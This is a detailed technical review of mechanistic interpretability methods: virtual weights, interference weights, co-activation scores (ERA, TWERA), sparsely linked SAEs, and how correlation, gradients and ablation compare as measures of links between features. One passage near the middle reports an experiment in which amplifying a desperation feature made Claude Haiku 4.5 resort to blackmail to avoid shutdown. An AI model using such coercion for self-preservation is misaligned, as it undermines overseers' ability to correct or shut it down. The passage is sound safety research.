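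For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse GPT-2 carried 80% of the influence from the features for "large" to the answer "small", while the original GPT-2 needed more than forty. Draye and colleagues see this as agreeing with Kamath and colleagues' analysis of a similar French prompt in Claude. However, features for "opposite" acted on the query side in Claude but on the key side in the sparse GPT-2, where the query depended mainly on features for bracketed tokens. The two models may solve the problem differently. Likewise, a circuit in the sparse GPT-2 isn't necessarily the one the original GPT-2 used, even though their predictions are almost equally good.

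## Weighting connections by how often features fire together

An attribution graph covers one prompt. To find out whether an upstream feature usually drives a downstream one, a researcher could build thousands of graphs and average their edges. It is quicker to take the part of each edge that is the same on every prompt and use co-activation to estimate how much that part matters in practice.

### The fixed part of an edge

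When transcoders replace a model's MLPs, an edge from a feature s to a later feature t combines what stays in the residual stream at the same token with what attention heads carry from earlier tokens.

Apart from the normalisation scale, the route through the residual stream has the same strength on every input. This strength is the *virtual weight*:

V(s→t) = (sum of s's decoder vectors for the layers before t reads) · (encoder vector of t)

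An ordinary transcoder feature has only one decoder vector, so its virtual weight is the fixed factor in the edges that Dunefsky and colleagues compute. Multiplying the virtual weight by s's activation on a prompt gives the residual-stream part of the edge for that prompt.

Virtual weights come from the trained matrices, so computing them requires no text. But almost every pair of features has one, and many of the largest are useless.

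### Large weights that do nothing

When a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, their directions can't all be perpendicular. Take three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart. A downstream feature that reads the first of them with a weight of 1 also reads each of the others with a weight of −0.5, whether or not those links are useful to the network. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such by-products *interference weights*. They say avoiding interference weights was the main reason for studying one prompt at a time.

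In one of Olah and colleagues' toy models, a small network has to imitate a computation with 128 inputs and 128 outputs. The computation uses only about 200 links, but the network passes everything through 16 dimensions, which gives all 16,384 input-output pairs a virtual weight. The real and interference weights overlap in size, so no cut-off separates them. In a simpler version, they trained the network twice from different random starts. The real weights matched across the two networks, but the interference weights differed.

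Language models show signs of the same problem. In 18L, the small research model of Ameisen and colleagues, many of the strongest virtual weights of a feature that promotes names of games link it to features with no clear connection to games. They also sampled 1,000 features and checked whether linked features fired together across about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest one in a million positive weights, a significant share linked features that never fired together.

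If an upstream feature s and a downstream feature t never fire together in a sample of text, a positive weight from s to t has no direct effect on t anywhere in that sample. Whenever s is on, t is already off, and removing s can only push t further below its threshold. This reasoning fails for negative weights, because a strong negative weight may be the reason the two features never fire together. The sample could also have missed the rare tokens on which a positive weight matters.

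Other interference weights do affect the output and make it worse. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied a one-layer transformer that can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to the output favours "utions", which would spell "INutions". That continuation never occurs in the training text, so any effect this weight has on the prediction makes it worse.

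### Two scores that combine weights with co-activation

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to filter out interference. *Expected residual attribution* (ERA), which Dunefsky and colleagues had also computed, is the average residual-stream edge over a dataset, counting only tokens on which the downstream feature fires:

ERA(s→t) = V(s→t) × mean of (s's activation if t is active, otherwise 0)

Weak activations are often hard to interpret, so the second score gives more weight to tokens on which t fires strongly. This is *target-weighted expected residual attribution*, or TWERA:

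TWERA(s→t) = V(s→t) × mean of (s's activation × t's activation) / mean of t's activation

Suppose s fires on 100 of 10,000 tokens, always with an activation of 2. Four downstream features have an activation of 3 whenever they fire. Feature D would also fire on the tokens where s fires, but s keeps it off.

| Downstream feature | Virtual weight | Tokens where it fires | Tokens where s fires too | ERA | TWERA |
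|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 80 | 60 | 0.012 | 1.5 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.0004 | 2 |
| D | −4 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A looks like the main feature that s drives if we consider only virtual weights. We drop A and keep B under either score, even though B's virtual weight is a fifth as large.

ERA and TWERA rank C differently. C fires on only two tokens, and ERA averages over all the text, so links to rare features score low. TWERA removes this penalty by dividing by the downstream feature's average activation, which puts C above B. But the TWERA score doesn't show that it is based on only two tokens.

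When Ameisen and colleagues ranked the game feature's links by TWERA, many more of the top links made sense. The most interpretable links from the old ranking, including one to a feature for ultimate frisbee, stayed near the top, while many unrelated ones dropped out of it.

### What the scores inherit

In the small example, counting alone couldn't separate the bystander b from the real cause u1. ERA and TWERA can, because b has a weight of zero, so its score is zero however often it fires with the downstream feature. But in a real model, interference gives most bystanders a small nonzero weight, and frequent co-activation can turn a small weight into a high score. With s as above, a weight of 0.2 to a feature that fires only alongside s has a TWERA of 0.4, while a weight of 1 to a feature that has s active on a tenth of its firings has a TWERA of 0.2.

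Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small virtual weights in 18L had high TWERA scores, so TWERA reorders the links as well as removing interference. *Circuit Insights* (2025) objects that the result depends on the dataset used to count co-activations, which limits its reliability as a weight-based method. Some dependence is unavoidable, since a link can matter in computer code and never in news articles, but a TWERA ranking means little unless the reader knows which text was used to compute it.

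Co-activation also misses suppression. The link from s to D gets the same score as the useless link from s to A, although s lowers D's preactivation by 8 every time it fires. Scoring links this way can drop the most important one in a circuit. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar names switch off "can't answer" features. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan but not one about the invented "Michael Batkin" requires these suppressive links.

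Turner and colleagues avoid the problem by removing the link and recomputing the downstream activation, including the threshold, as in the repair for suppressed ReLU features. One of their features fires on line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but input from attention almost cancels their contribution, so position has little effect. The recomputed score instead highlights strong negative weights from other whitespace tokens, which stop the feature from firing on those tokens.

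Both scores also have the same limits as the edges they average. They can overshoot because they divide up the preactivation, and they leave out anything that attention carries between tokens.

Restricting the analysis to a narrow subject also reduces interference, without any weighting. Ameisen and colleagues ran 10,000 additions of numbers below 100 and kept only features that fired on at least ten of the additions, which left 2,931 features in 18L. Most of the virtual weights among these features made sense. Features for particular numbers fed features for combinations such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", and these fed features for the sum. This filter can keep suppressors because it only requires each feature to fire somewhere in the set, not that two features fire together.

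### How much a better filter could achieve

A more direct way to judge a virtual weight is to remove it and measure how much the network's loss rises. Doing this for every pair of features in a large model is impractical, so Olah and colleagues did it in their toy model to test four scores that take less compute: the raw weight, ERA, TWERA and the frequency of co-activation. They found the scores more promising for recovering the weights that matter most to the loss than for recovering every real weight.

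In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment but froze one of the network's two matrices. They also added two methods to the comparison. The first, expected gradients, is a version of integrated gradients that samples random points on the path. The second leaves the trained network unchanged and learns a score for each link, adjusting the scores so that the loss stays low however many of the top-ranked links are kept. Both methods were much better at finding the known links than the four scores that take little compute. Keeping only the weights that the learned method ranked highest gave a lower loss than keeping all of them, which fits the idea that interference does harm. Learning a score for every pair is feasible for 16,384 links, but not for the trillions of pairs in a large dictionary.

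Turner and colleagues' results suggest that even a perfect filter would leave too many weights to read. Their transformer has 2.9 million parameters but 331 million virtual weights between its tokens, positions, features and outputs. They ranked these weights by estimated effect on the output probabilities, a measure they consider quite similar to ERA and TWERA. Removing the bottom 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01, from about 3.4, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07.

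The remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights. They also directly measured how a random sample of 7,765 weights affected the loss, and nearly half helped the model on average. If the benefits simply add up, keeping 90% of the total benefit would take about 2.4% of the weights, or 8 million, which is almost three times the number of parameters in the original model. They conclude that better features would help more than a better score.

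### Can downstream links predict what a feature does?

A feature's label usually comes from the text that activates it most and the output tokens it promotes directly. Two features can match on both and still have different effects. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 gives the example of two features for "green" that are both active when a model answers "What is the color of grass?" Inhibiting one changes the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other has no effect.

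The two features' strongest downstream links, ranked by TWERA, suggest why only one of them changes the answer. That feature leads to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green", while the other leads to features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes. The researchers therefore ran a new test in which they asked for the hex value of green. Inhibiting the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

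They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when inhibited. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates from most to least likely, using different information each time. The researchers varied the order of the candidates and converted the position of the right feature to a scale from 0 (always first) to 1 (always last):

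normalised rank = (position − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Top activating examples | 0.457 |
| Examples and top output tokens | 0.446 |
| Examples and downstream features by TWERA | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were barely better than random guessing, which would average 0.5. Adding downstream features to the examples helped more than adding output tokens. But in a group of four, the improvement from 0.457 to 0.381 only moves the right feature from an average position of 2.4 to 2.1.

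Ten groups are too few to draw a firm conclusion from the gain of 0.076, which could come entirely from a single group in which the right feature moved from near the bottom of the ranking to the top. Repeating each ranking with the candidates in a different order reduces noise from the ordering but adds no new groups, and the results have no error bars.

The test also doesn't show that weighting by co-activation helped, because no condition ranked downstream features by raw virtual weight. The hex-code prediction is more persuasive, since the links suggested a specific result that the experiment then confirmed. The researchers also compared features related to desperation in a scenario where Claude Haiku 4.5 could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Only one feature had links that suggested acting on desperation instead of discussing it, and only that feature made the model resort to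 blackmail when they turned it up. These results are good reasons to look at a feature's downstream links before choosing which features to test, but the features still need to be tested.

### Training features to have fewer links

Filtering starts from features whose training ignored the links between them. One can instead make sparse links part of the training.

*Jacobian SAEs*, from Farnik and colleagues, are a pair of SAEs trained together on the input and output of an MLP. As Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *SCALAR*, describe them, the loss is

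reconstruction error + λ × (sum of |∂(downstream feature)/∂(upstream feature)| over all pairs)

The penalty λ encourages features whose slopes with respect to one another are mostly near zero. If each TopK SAE keeps 10 features, at most 100 slopes are nonzero on any token, so the penalty is quick to compute. The set of strong links can still change from token to token. The penalty covers only slopes between active features, so it doesn't count the effect of an upstream feature that keeps a downstream one inactive.

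Attention and ordinary normalisation make the derivatives much harder to compute. For GPT-2 small with 1,024 tokens, the full table of derivatives for one attention layer would take up 2.25 terabytes. Fillingham and colleagues replaced normalisation with a function that acts on each number separately, but they still couldn't use the method across whole transformer blocks.

*Sparsely connected cross-layer transcoders* put the restriction on virtual weights instead. Training learns an on-off switch for each one, with a penalty for every link left on:

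preactivation of t = sum over s of (switch × V(s→t) × activation of s)

The switches are the same for every input, so the surviving links form one graph for the whole dataset, and negative links can survive too. Memory is the main obstacle, because the number of switches grows with the square of the number of features. Considering only pairs that often fire together would save memory but would again miss features that suppress others. In a first trial on Pythia-70M, allowing more links improved the reconstruction of activations, but so many features never fired that the result shows little about how well the method could work. Sparse training can also change the mechanism it is meant to reveal. Turner and colleagues point to a replication of work on transformers with mostly zero weights, which found that small, readable circuits could be unfaithful to the model's computation.

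Fillingham and colleagues introduced *Staircase SAEs* to address the near-copies that separate SAEs learn for features carried through the residual stream. Every layer's SAE draws on one shared dictionary. The first SAE can use the first block of features, the second can use the first two, and so on. Each SAE has its own biases, so it can switch off earlier features that don't help at its layer. At any layer, 55–75% of the active features came from earlier blocks. In a blind comparison on GPT-2 small, evaluators found these features about as interpretable as ordinary ones.

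### Measuring how sparse the links are

Fillingham and colleagues compared these SAEs with a benchmark called SCALAR. For a pair of SAEs, it works as follows:

1. Score every link with integrated gradients at 576 points sampled from the training data, and rank the links by the root mean square of their scores.
2. Keep the top n links. To compute each downstream feature, switch off all upstream features that no longer have a link to it.
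3. Measure how far the model's output probabilities move from the original (their KL divergence).
4. Repeat for values of n from one link to all of them, and take the area under the curve.

A lower area is better because it means fewer links are enough to preserve the model's behaviour. The *relative* score divides the area by the number of possible links.

Most of the tests used a four-layer model with 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare. Across its MLPs, Jacobian SAEs lowered the total area by 8.5% compared with TopK SAEs. They did better in the two middle layers but worse in the first and last.

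The modest total reflects a trade-off, because the area includes damage from poor reconstruction as well as from missing links. When Fillingham and colleagues measured only the damage from cutting links, the strongest penalty they tried reduced the area in the third layer almost elevenfold, but it made that layer's main score more than twice as bad. The Jacobian penalty can therefore make links much sparser, but at that strength the SAEs reconstruct the model's activations less well.

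For Staircase SAEs across whole transformer blocks, the relative score improved by 63%, but the area itself got 29% worse. The two differ because the relative score divides the area by the number of possible links, and Staircase SAEs have larger dictionaries. At the last block, a Staircase pair has 2.26 times the area of a TopK pair but 20 times as many possible links, so its relative score is 89% better. Fillingham and colleagues acknowledge that inactive features can inflate the relative score. Across the MLP together with its residual connection, the area fell by 19%, which is better evidence that sharing features can reduce the number of links. The 39% improvement on GPT-2 small is again in the relative score.

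Neither score is very informative about graphs small enough for a person to read. Each pair of TopK SAEs has 262,144 possible links, and every extra link has equal weight in the area, so half of the range lies above 131,000 links. If an SAE's best 100 links preserved the model's behaviour much better, its score would hardly change.

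## How far co-activation, gradients and ablation agree

The table below compares the three methods on the small network with some added features. COPY = u1 is a new downstream feature. The new upstream feature a has an activation of 1 on every token, and a second new downstream feature, SHIFTED = ReLU(u1 + a − 1), depends on it. The correlations come from the same 100 tokens as before, and the other two columns are for a single token on which u1, u2, b and a are all 1.

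| Link | Pattern | Pearson correlation | Gradient times activation | Ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 → COPY | Copied feature | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| u1 → AND | Joint cause | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| b → AND | Common cause | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| a → SHIFTED | Always active | undefined | 1 | 1 |
| u1 → OR | Redundancy | 0.76 | 0 | 0 (1 if u2 goes too) |
| u2 → INHIBITION | Inhibition | −0.17 | 0 | −1 |

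With a common cause, here whatever makes b fire with u1, only the correlation is misled.

Conversely, correlation can't detect a constant contribution from an always-active feature, however large. The correlation for a is undefined because a never varies, which makes the formula divide by zero. A real feature of this kind would vary a little, and its correlation would be near zero if that variation were unrelated to the downstream feature. The gradient score is 1, but only because it compares a with zero. Attribution patching between two prompts would give a score of zero, because a has the same value in both.

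Of the three measures, only correlation picks out u1 for the redundant features, and only ablation gives a clear result for inhibition.

All three methods should agree on features that the residual stream copies forward, such as the passed-through features in GPT-2 with correlations of at least 0.95. The downstream activation is a nearly linear function of the upstream one, so the gradient at one point also predicts the effect of ablating the upstream feature. A test that includes many copied features will overstate how well the methods agree on newly computed ones.

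No study appears to have scored the same feature-to-feature links with all three methods. The available studies compare two methods at a time, and some measure effects on the model's output instead of on another feature.

### Co-activation against ablation

Balcells and colleagues tested each of their four similarity measures by ablation. They divided the range of scores into ten bins, such as correlations between 0.1 and 0.2, and drew ten random pairs per bin for each of the 11 pairs of adjacent layers. That makes about 1,100 pairs per measure, out of six billion. For each pair, they measured the average ablation effect, ignoring its sign.

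The mean effect rose with the score for all four measures, most weakly for Jaccard similarity. The paper shows this in box plots without a summary number, and calls the measures at least weak indicators of the causal effect.

Sampling every bin equally makes a trend easier to see, but it doesn't show what share of the edges in the full graph are causal. The highest bins must also contain many copied features, which could account for much of the rise. The effects are also noisy because they are in raw activation units, and some features have much larger activations than others.

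Redundancy, however, makes co-activation look worse than it is. As in the OR row of the table, a pair can have a high co-activation score and no ablation effect even though the upstream feature is a real cause of the downstream one.

A much larger check comes from Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*. They looked for triples in Pythia-160M, in which a feature s in the residual stream after layer 7 and a feature m in the MLP output of layer 8 together predict a target feature t in the stream after layer 8. They scored each triple on activations from 20 million tokens:

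interaction = (mean of t when s and m fire − mean of t when s fires − mean of t when m fires + overall mean of t) / standard deviation of t

In the small example, u1 and u2 get an interaction score of (1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.1) / 0.3 = 0.33 for AND, while u1 and the bystander b get (0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.1) / 0.3 = −1.33.

Filtering out triples with too little data left 262,735 candidates. For each one, m's contribution was removed from the MLP output on tokens where both s and m were active, and the result was encoded again. The target changed by at least two of its own standard deviations in 38,125 cases (14.5%).

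That share is low, given how easily a rare feature can meet the criterion. If a feature fires on one token in 1,000 with an activation of 10, its standard deviation over all tokens is about 0.32. A change of 0.63, or 6% of its activation, would count as strong.

The highest-ranked candidates did better. In a smaller experiment, Droste and colleagues removed s and measured the change in m for the top 4,096 pairs, and 91.9% met the same criterion. In Gemma 3 4B, they tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples, and about 40% had a strong effect. These tests involve a different link and a different model, so their results can't be compared directly with the 14.5%, but they suggest co-activation is more useful for drawing up a shortlist than for building a complete graph.

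Droste and colleagues also found that 88% of the triples with strong effects had decoder cosine similarities below 0.7, both between s and t and between m and t. Comparing two decoder vectors leaves out t's encoder, so this result doesn't show that weights are a poor guide in general. Because the MLP output is added to the stream, m's activation times its virtual weight to t would have predicted the change in t's preactivation exactly.

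### What overlapped in the single-cell models

The 91–95% overlap that Kendiukhov reports for Geneformer is close to what a random set of target features would give. The table compares the share of ablation-affected features that had a strong co-firing partner in the earlier layer with the same share for all 4,608 features in the target layer.

| Layers | Features affected by ablation | Of these, with a co-firing partner | Of all features, with a co-firing partner |
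|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 5 | 1,113 | 90.6% | 89.0% |
| 5 → 11 | 996 | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| 11 → 17 | 881 | 91.7% | 91.3% |

The study also didn't compare ablation with co-firing on any edge. Upstream features were chosen for ablation by how well they could be labeled from biological databases, and for the co-firing graph by how often they fired with others. The two sets had no features in common, so no edge had both scores.

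An edge-by-edge comparison might have looked quite different, because a graph of features that fire together unusually often would tend to miss links where one feature suppresses another. For 80% of the ablation edges, removing the upstream feature lowered the downstream one. Kendiukhov calls these edges "inhibitory", though most researchers would call them excitatory. In the other 20%, removal raised the downstream feature, so the upstream feature was suppressing it. This share was about 35% in scGPT, another single-cell model.

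The data for a proper comparison may already exist. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) ablates all 4,065 features that fire often enough at layer 5 of Geneformer. The ablations took less than 18 hours and revealed 1.39 million significant links to layers 6, 11 and 17, but the paper doesn't compare these links with co-firing scores.

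In the same paper, Kendiukhov removed features in groups to look for redundancy. Removing two related features together produced 74% of the sum of their separate effects, and removing three produced 59%. Kendiukhov takes this as evidence of massive redundancy and against logic gates that need several features at once.

The small example suggests a different reading. Removing both inputs to an AND gate has only half the effect of the two separate removals added together, so an AND gate produces this kind of shortfall. The joint effect exceeds the sum for an OR gate. Only 7 of the 5,000 effects Kendiukhov examined were larger than the sum. If anything, this suggests that the redundancy that hides causes from single ablations is rare in Geneformer, although the test covered only eight groups of three features.

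### Gradients against ablation

Li directly compared gradients with ablation on links between features. At 512 positions in text, Li set each active upstream feature to zero, reran the next block of the model and compared the true changes in all downstream features with the changes that gradients predicted. The error is the size of the mistake divided by the size of the true change, so a perfect prediction scores 0 and a prediction of no change scores 1. The table gives median errors for four pairs of public SAEs. The last column gives the errors from using gradients to predict every feature's preactivation and then reapplying the SAE's selection rule.

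| Model and layers | SAE type | Gradient, original selection | Gradient, selection redone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, 3 → 4 | TopK | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| Pythia-160M, 6 → 7 | TopK | 0.774 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, 3 → 4 | TopK | 0.794 | 0.128 |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, 3 → 4 | ReLU | 0.075 | 0.022 |

The last two rows use the same model and layers, but the ordinary gradient's error is about ten times as large for the TopK SAEs. Most of the error therefore seems to come from the SAE's rule for choosing active features, and little from nonlinearity in the language model. Across five public TopK pairs, zeroing one upstream feature changed which downstream features were active in 74–89% of cases. The features that switched on or off then made up 73–84% of the squared change.

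The error also depends on the size of the change. When Li reduced a feature by 10% instead of removing it, the error on the first pair fell from 0.739 to 0.017. When Li removed all 16 active features at once, redoing the selection no longer helped, giving an error of 0.670 compared with 0.631 for the ordinary gradient.

These results also raise doubts about using ablation as the standard of comparison for TopK features. Li put the predicted downstream activations back into Pythia-70M and measured the change in the model's preference for a verb that agrees with the subject. Over 4,893 interventions, predictions made by redoing the TopK selection were off by 0.285 logits on average, compared with 0.146 for the ordinary gradient and 0.237 for predicting no change.

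So the more accurate predictions of features gave worse predictions of the model's behaviour. This happened because the SAE's reconstruction changes much more than the model's own activations when one feature replaces another. In a real ablation, the SAE's reconstruction error also changes and cancels the excess change, but Li's patch kept that error fixed. A large ablation effect on a TopK feature can therefore correspond to only a small change inside the model, at least for this pair of SAEs and this task.

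The same method can give different graphs when the SAEs differ. Li trained several TopK SAEs from different random starts and rewrote the gradient graph of one in terms of another's features. This recovered 85% of the graph, by squared size, when all of the second SAE's features were available, but only 47% when the second graph kept only its active features. Adding back the tenth of inactive features closest to the cut-off made up 73% of that drop, so much of the disagreement came from features that narrowly missed being active.

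Other comparisons avoid the selection problem. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports "substantial agreement" between gradient edges and the effects of interventions on 300 conversations. It measures the change in the target's preactivation, so thresholds and competition between features can't affect the result. But it tests only the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph, so it can reveal false alarms but not missed causes. The 0.72 correlation that Ameisen and colleagues found covers many more pairs, but only among features already in the graph.

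Integrated gradients and AtP* can both bring gradient scores closer to exact patching, but most of the evidence for this is about effects on the model's output.

### What observation alone can't determine

A downstream feature d might follow any of these three rules:

d = u1

d = b

d = 3·u1 − 2·b

Since b and u1 always have the same activation in our example, all three rules give the same value of d on every token. Any score based on observed activations is therefore the same under all three rules and can't be used to tell which is right, however much text of this kind we collect. But when both features are 1, the ablation effect of b is 0 under the first rule, 1 under the second and −2 under the third.

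*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves a general version of this. Suppose an intervention, on average, moves the model's activations partly in a direction along which they never vary in the observed data. The data would be the same whatever the slope of the model's response to that movement, so they are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. The proof assumes that we don't already know enough about the model to rule out any of these slopes. With access to the weights, we can get the slope directly by computing the gradient.

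The condition held in their experiments. They compared prompts with the same task, answer and length, so each group had at most 11 prompts. The activations from 11 prompts can vary in at most ten directions, while the activation space has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. In the median case, more than 99.9% of the change made by steering (adding a feature's direction to the activations) lay outside the observed directions.

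With millions of tokens, the activations would vary in many more directions, and the theorem might no longer apply. But more tokens wouldn't fix a score computed from only two features at a time. If b fires with u1 on 99% of tokens, the remaining 1% contains the information needed to tell them apart, but the correlation between b and d doesn't use it.

### Three sources of the gap

Guo and colleagues compare an observed association with an intervention by using the association to predict the intervention's effect. They fit a linear probe, a straight line that predicts the model's output from a feature's activation across prompts. For a single feature and a single output, the line's slope is the correlation on a different scale. They then multiply the slope by the average change the intervention makes to the feature's activation, which gives the predicted change in the output.

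They then show that the gap between this prediction and the gradient's splits exactly into three terms:

probe prediction − gradient prediction = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance

The Stein residual arises when the slope across prompts differs from the average of the slopes at individual prompts. For example, an attention head may attend fully to a token on some prompts and ignore it on others. The output then rises with the feature across prompts, although the gradient is close to zero on each one. Here the probe may estimate the effect of removing the feature better than the gradient does.

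The omitted-variable term comes from anything that varies with the feature in the data but stays fixed during the intervention. If d = u1, a probe on b has a slope of 1 because b and u1 always rise together. The gradient with respect to b is 0, and this term accounts for the entire gap between the slope and the gradient.

The edit-gradient covariance matters because ablation removes more where a feature is more active, and the model may also be more sensitive there. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest, with a slope of 1 where it fires and 0 elsewhere. Ablating it lowers the output by 1 on average, but multiplying the average activation by the average slope gives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The covariance is zero when steering adds the same amount on every prompt.

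### Testing the predictions on four models

Guo and colleagues studied GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using one residual-stream SAE for each model. Their 11 tasks included naming capitals, finding antonyms and subtracting two-digit numbers. They selected features with an existing statistical test of how much each one helps predict the probability of the right answer, then ablated those features one at a time.

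The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether an ablation would make the answer more or less likely, excluding ablations that had no effect. Errors are in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability within a task.

| Model | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe | Average error, gradient | Average error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
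| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The experiments measured effects only on the model's output, not on other features, so the table doesn't show how often a gradient edge between two features has the right sign.

The probe's results are worse than a coin toss because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of no change as a miss, not because the probe usually predicts the wrong sign. It reads only the last token of the prompt, so it predicts no change for a feature that never fires there. Across the four models, the probe and the gradient both predicted a non-negligible effect for 331 combinations of feature and task, and they agreed on the sign in 217 (66%).

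Giving the probe the feature's average over all tokens helped only partly. The probe then rarely failed to detect the ablation at all, but the sign of its predicted effect still differed from the gradient's in 16–54% of cases, depending on the model and the type of average. It also still tended to predict effects that were much too large.

The gradient predicted the sign of an effect more reliably than its size. Within a task, its predictions had an average correlation with the true effects of 0.94 on GPT-2 and 0.97 on Llama, but only about 0.6 on the two Gemma models. The Llama results come from just 23 combinations of feature and task.

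The gradient's linear estimate of a feature's effect becomes less reliable as steering changes the feature by larger amounts. For features with the steepest probe slopes, the gradient was closer than the probe to the true effect of a small change in all 380 cases. The probe's slope was typically 130 to 400 times too steep. When steering changed the statistically selected features by their maximum activation, the gradient's estimate was off by more than half its own size in 4–24% of cases, depending on the model. At five times that change, it was off by that much in 65–74% of cases.

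The choice of method also affects which features look important. For a small steering change, the gradient correctly picked the feature with the largest effect per unit of change in all 28 combinations of model and task that had at least two selected features. The statistical test was right in 4 and the probe in 2, while random guessing would be right in about 3. For a change equal to the maximum activation, the gradient was right in 16. The gradients and the effects came from the same prompts, which somewhat favours the gradient.

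In a separate test on new prompts, sets of features chosen by gradient had larger ablation effects than sets chosen by correlation in every combination of model and task. Their advantage over sets chosen by the statistical test was too uncertain to be conclusive.

In one of the paper's examples, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that the statistical test ranked first barely changed this probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though this changed the activations only a quarter as much. The gradient closely predicted both results. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it is an illustration, not further evidence.

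### Active in one place, caused in another

Image models have the same problem. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) studied CLIP's image encoder, a transformer that divides a picture into patches much as a language model divides text into tokens. Researchers often label an SAE feature by looking at the patches where it is most active. But attention moves information between patches, so the patch where a feature fires may not contain what activated it.

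The CaFE method traces a feature's activation back to the input patches. In one picture, a feature for despair is most active on a patch of background floor, but CaFE attributes that activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the image. According to the paper, the feature fires only when the pills appear together with a frowning face.

Han and colleagues tested this by starting with a blank image and adding patches from the original, highest-ranked first. The feature's activation recovered faster when they ranked patches by attribution than when they ranked them by how active the feature was at each patch. AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to attention, gave the best results, ahead of plain and integrated gradients.

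The causes in this test are parts of the input, not upstream features. Even so, counting which features fire on the same patch would link the despair feature to other features active on the floor and miss those active on the pills.

To see how common such cases are, Han and colleagues checked the first 100 features in each layer by hand and flagged those that were most active away from their apparent causes. They found few before layer 9, and the share peaked at about 14% in layer 22. These figures depend on the accuracy of the attribution maps, which were used to locate the causes. The patch-adding test is more independent of the maps, but it uses partly blank images, which are unlike the ones the model normally handles.
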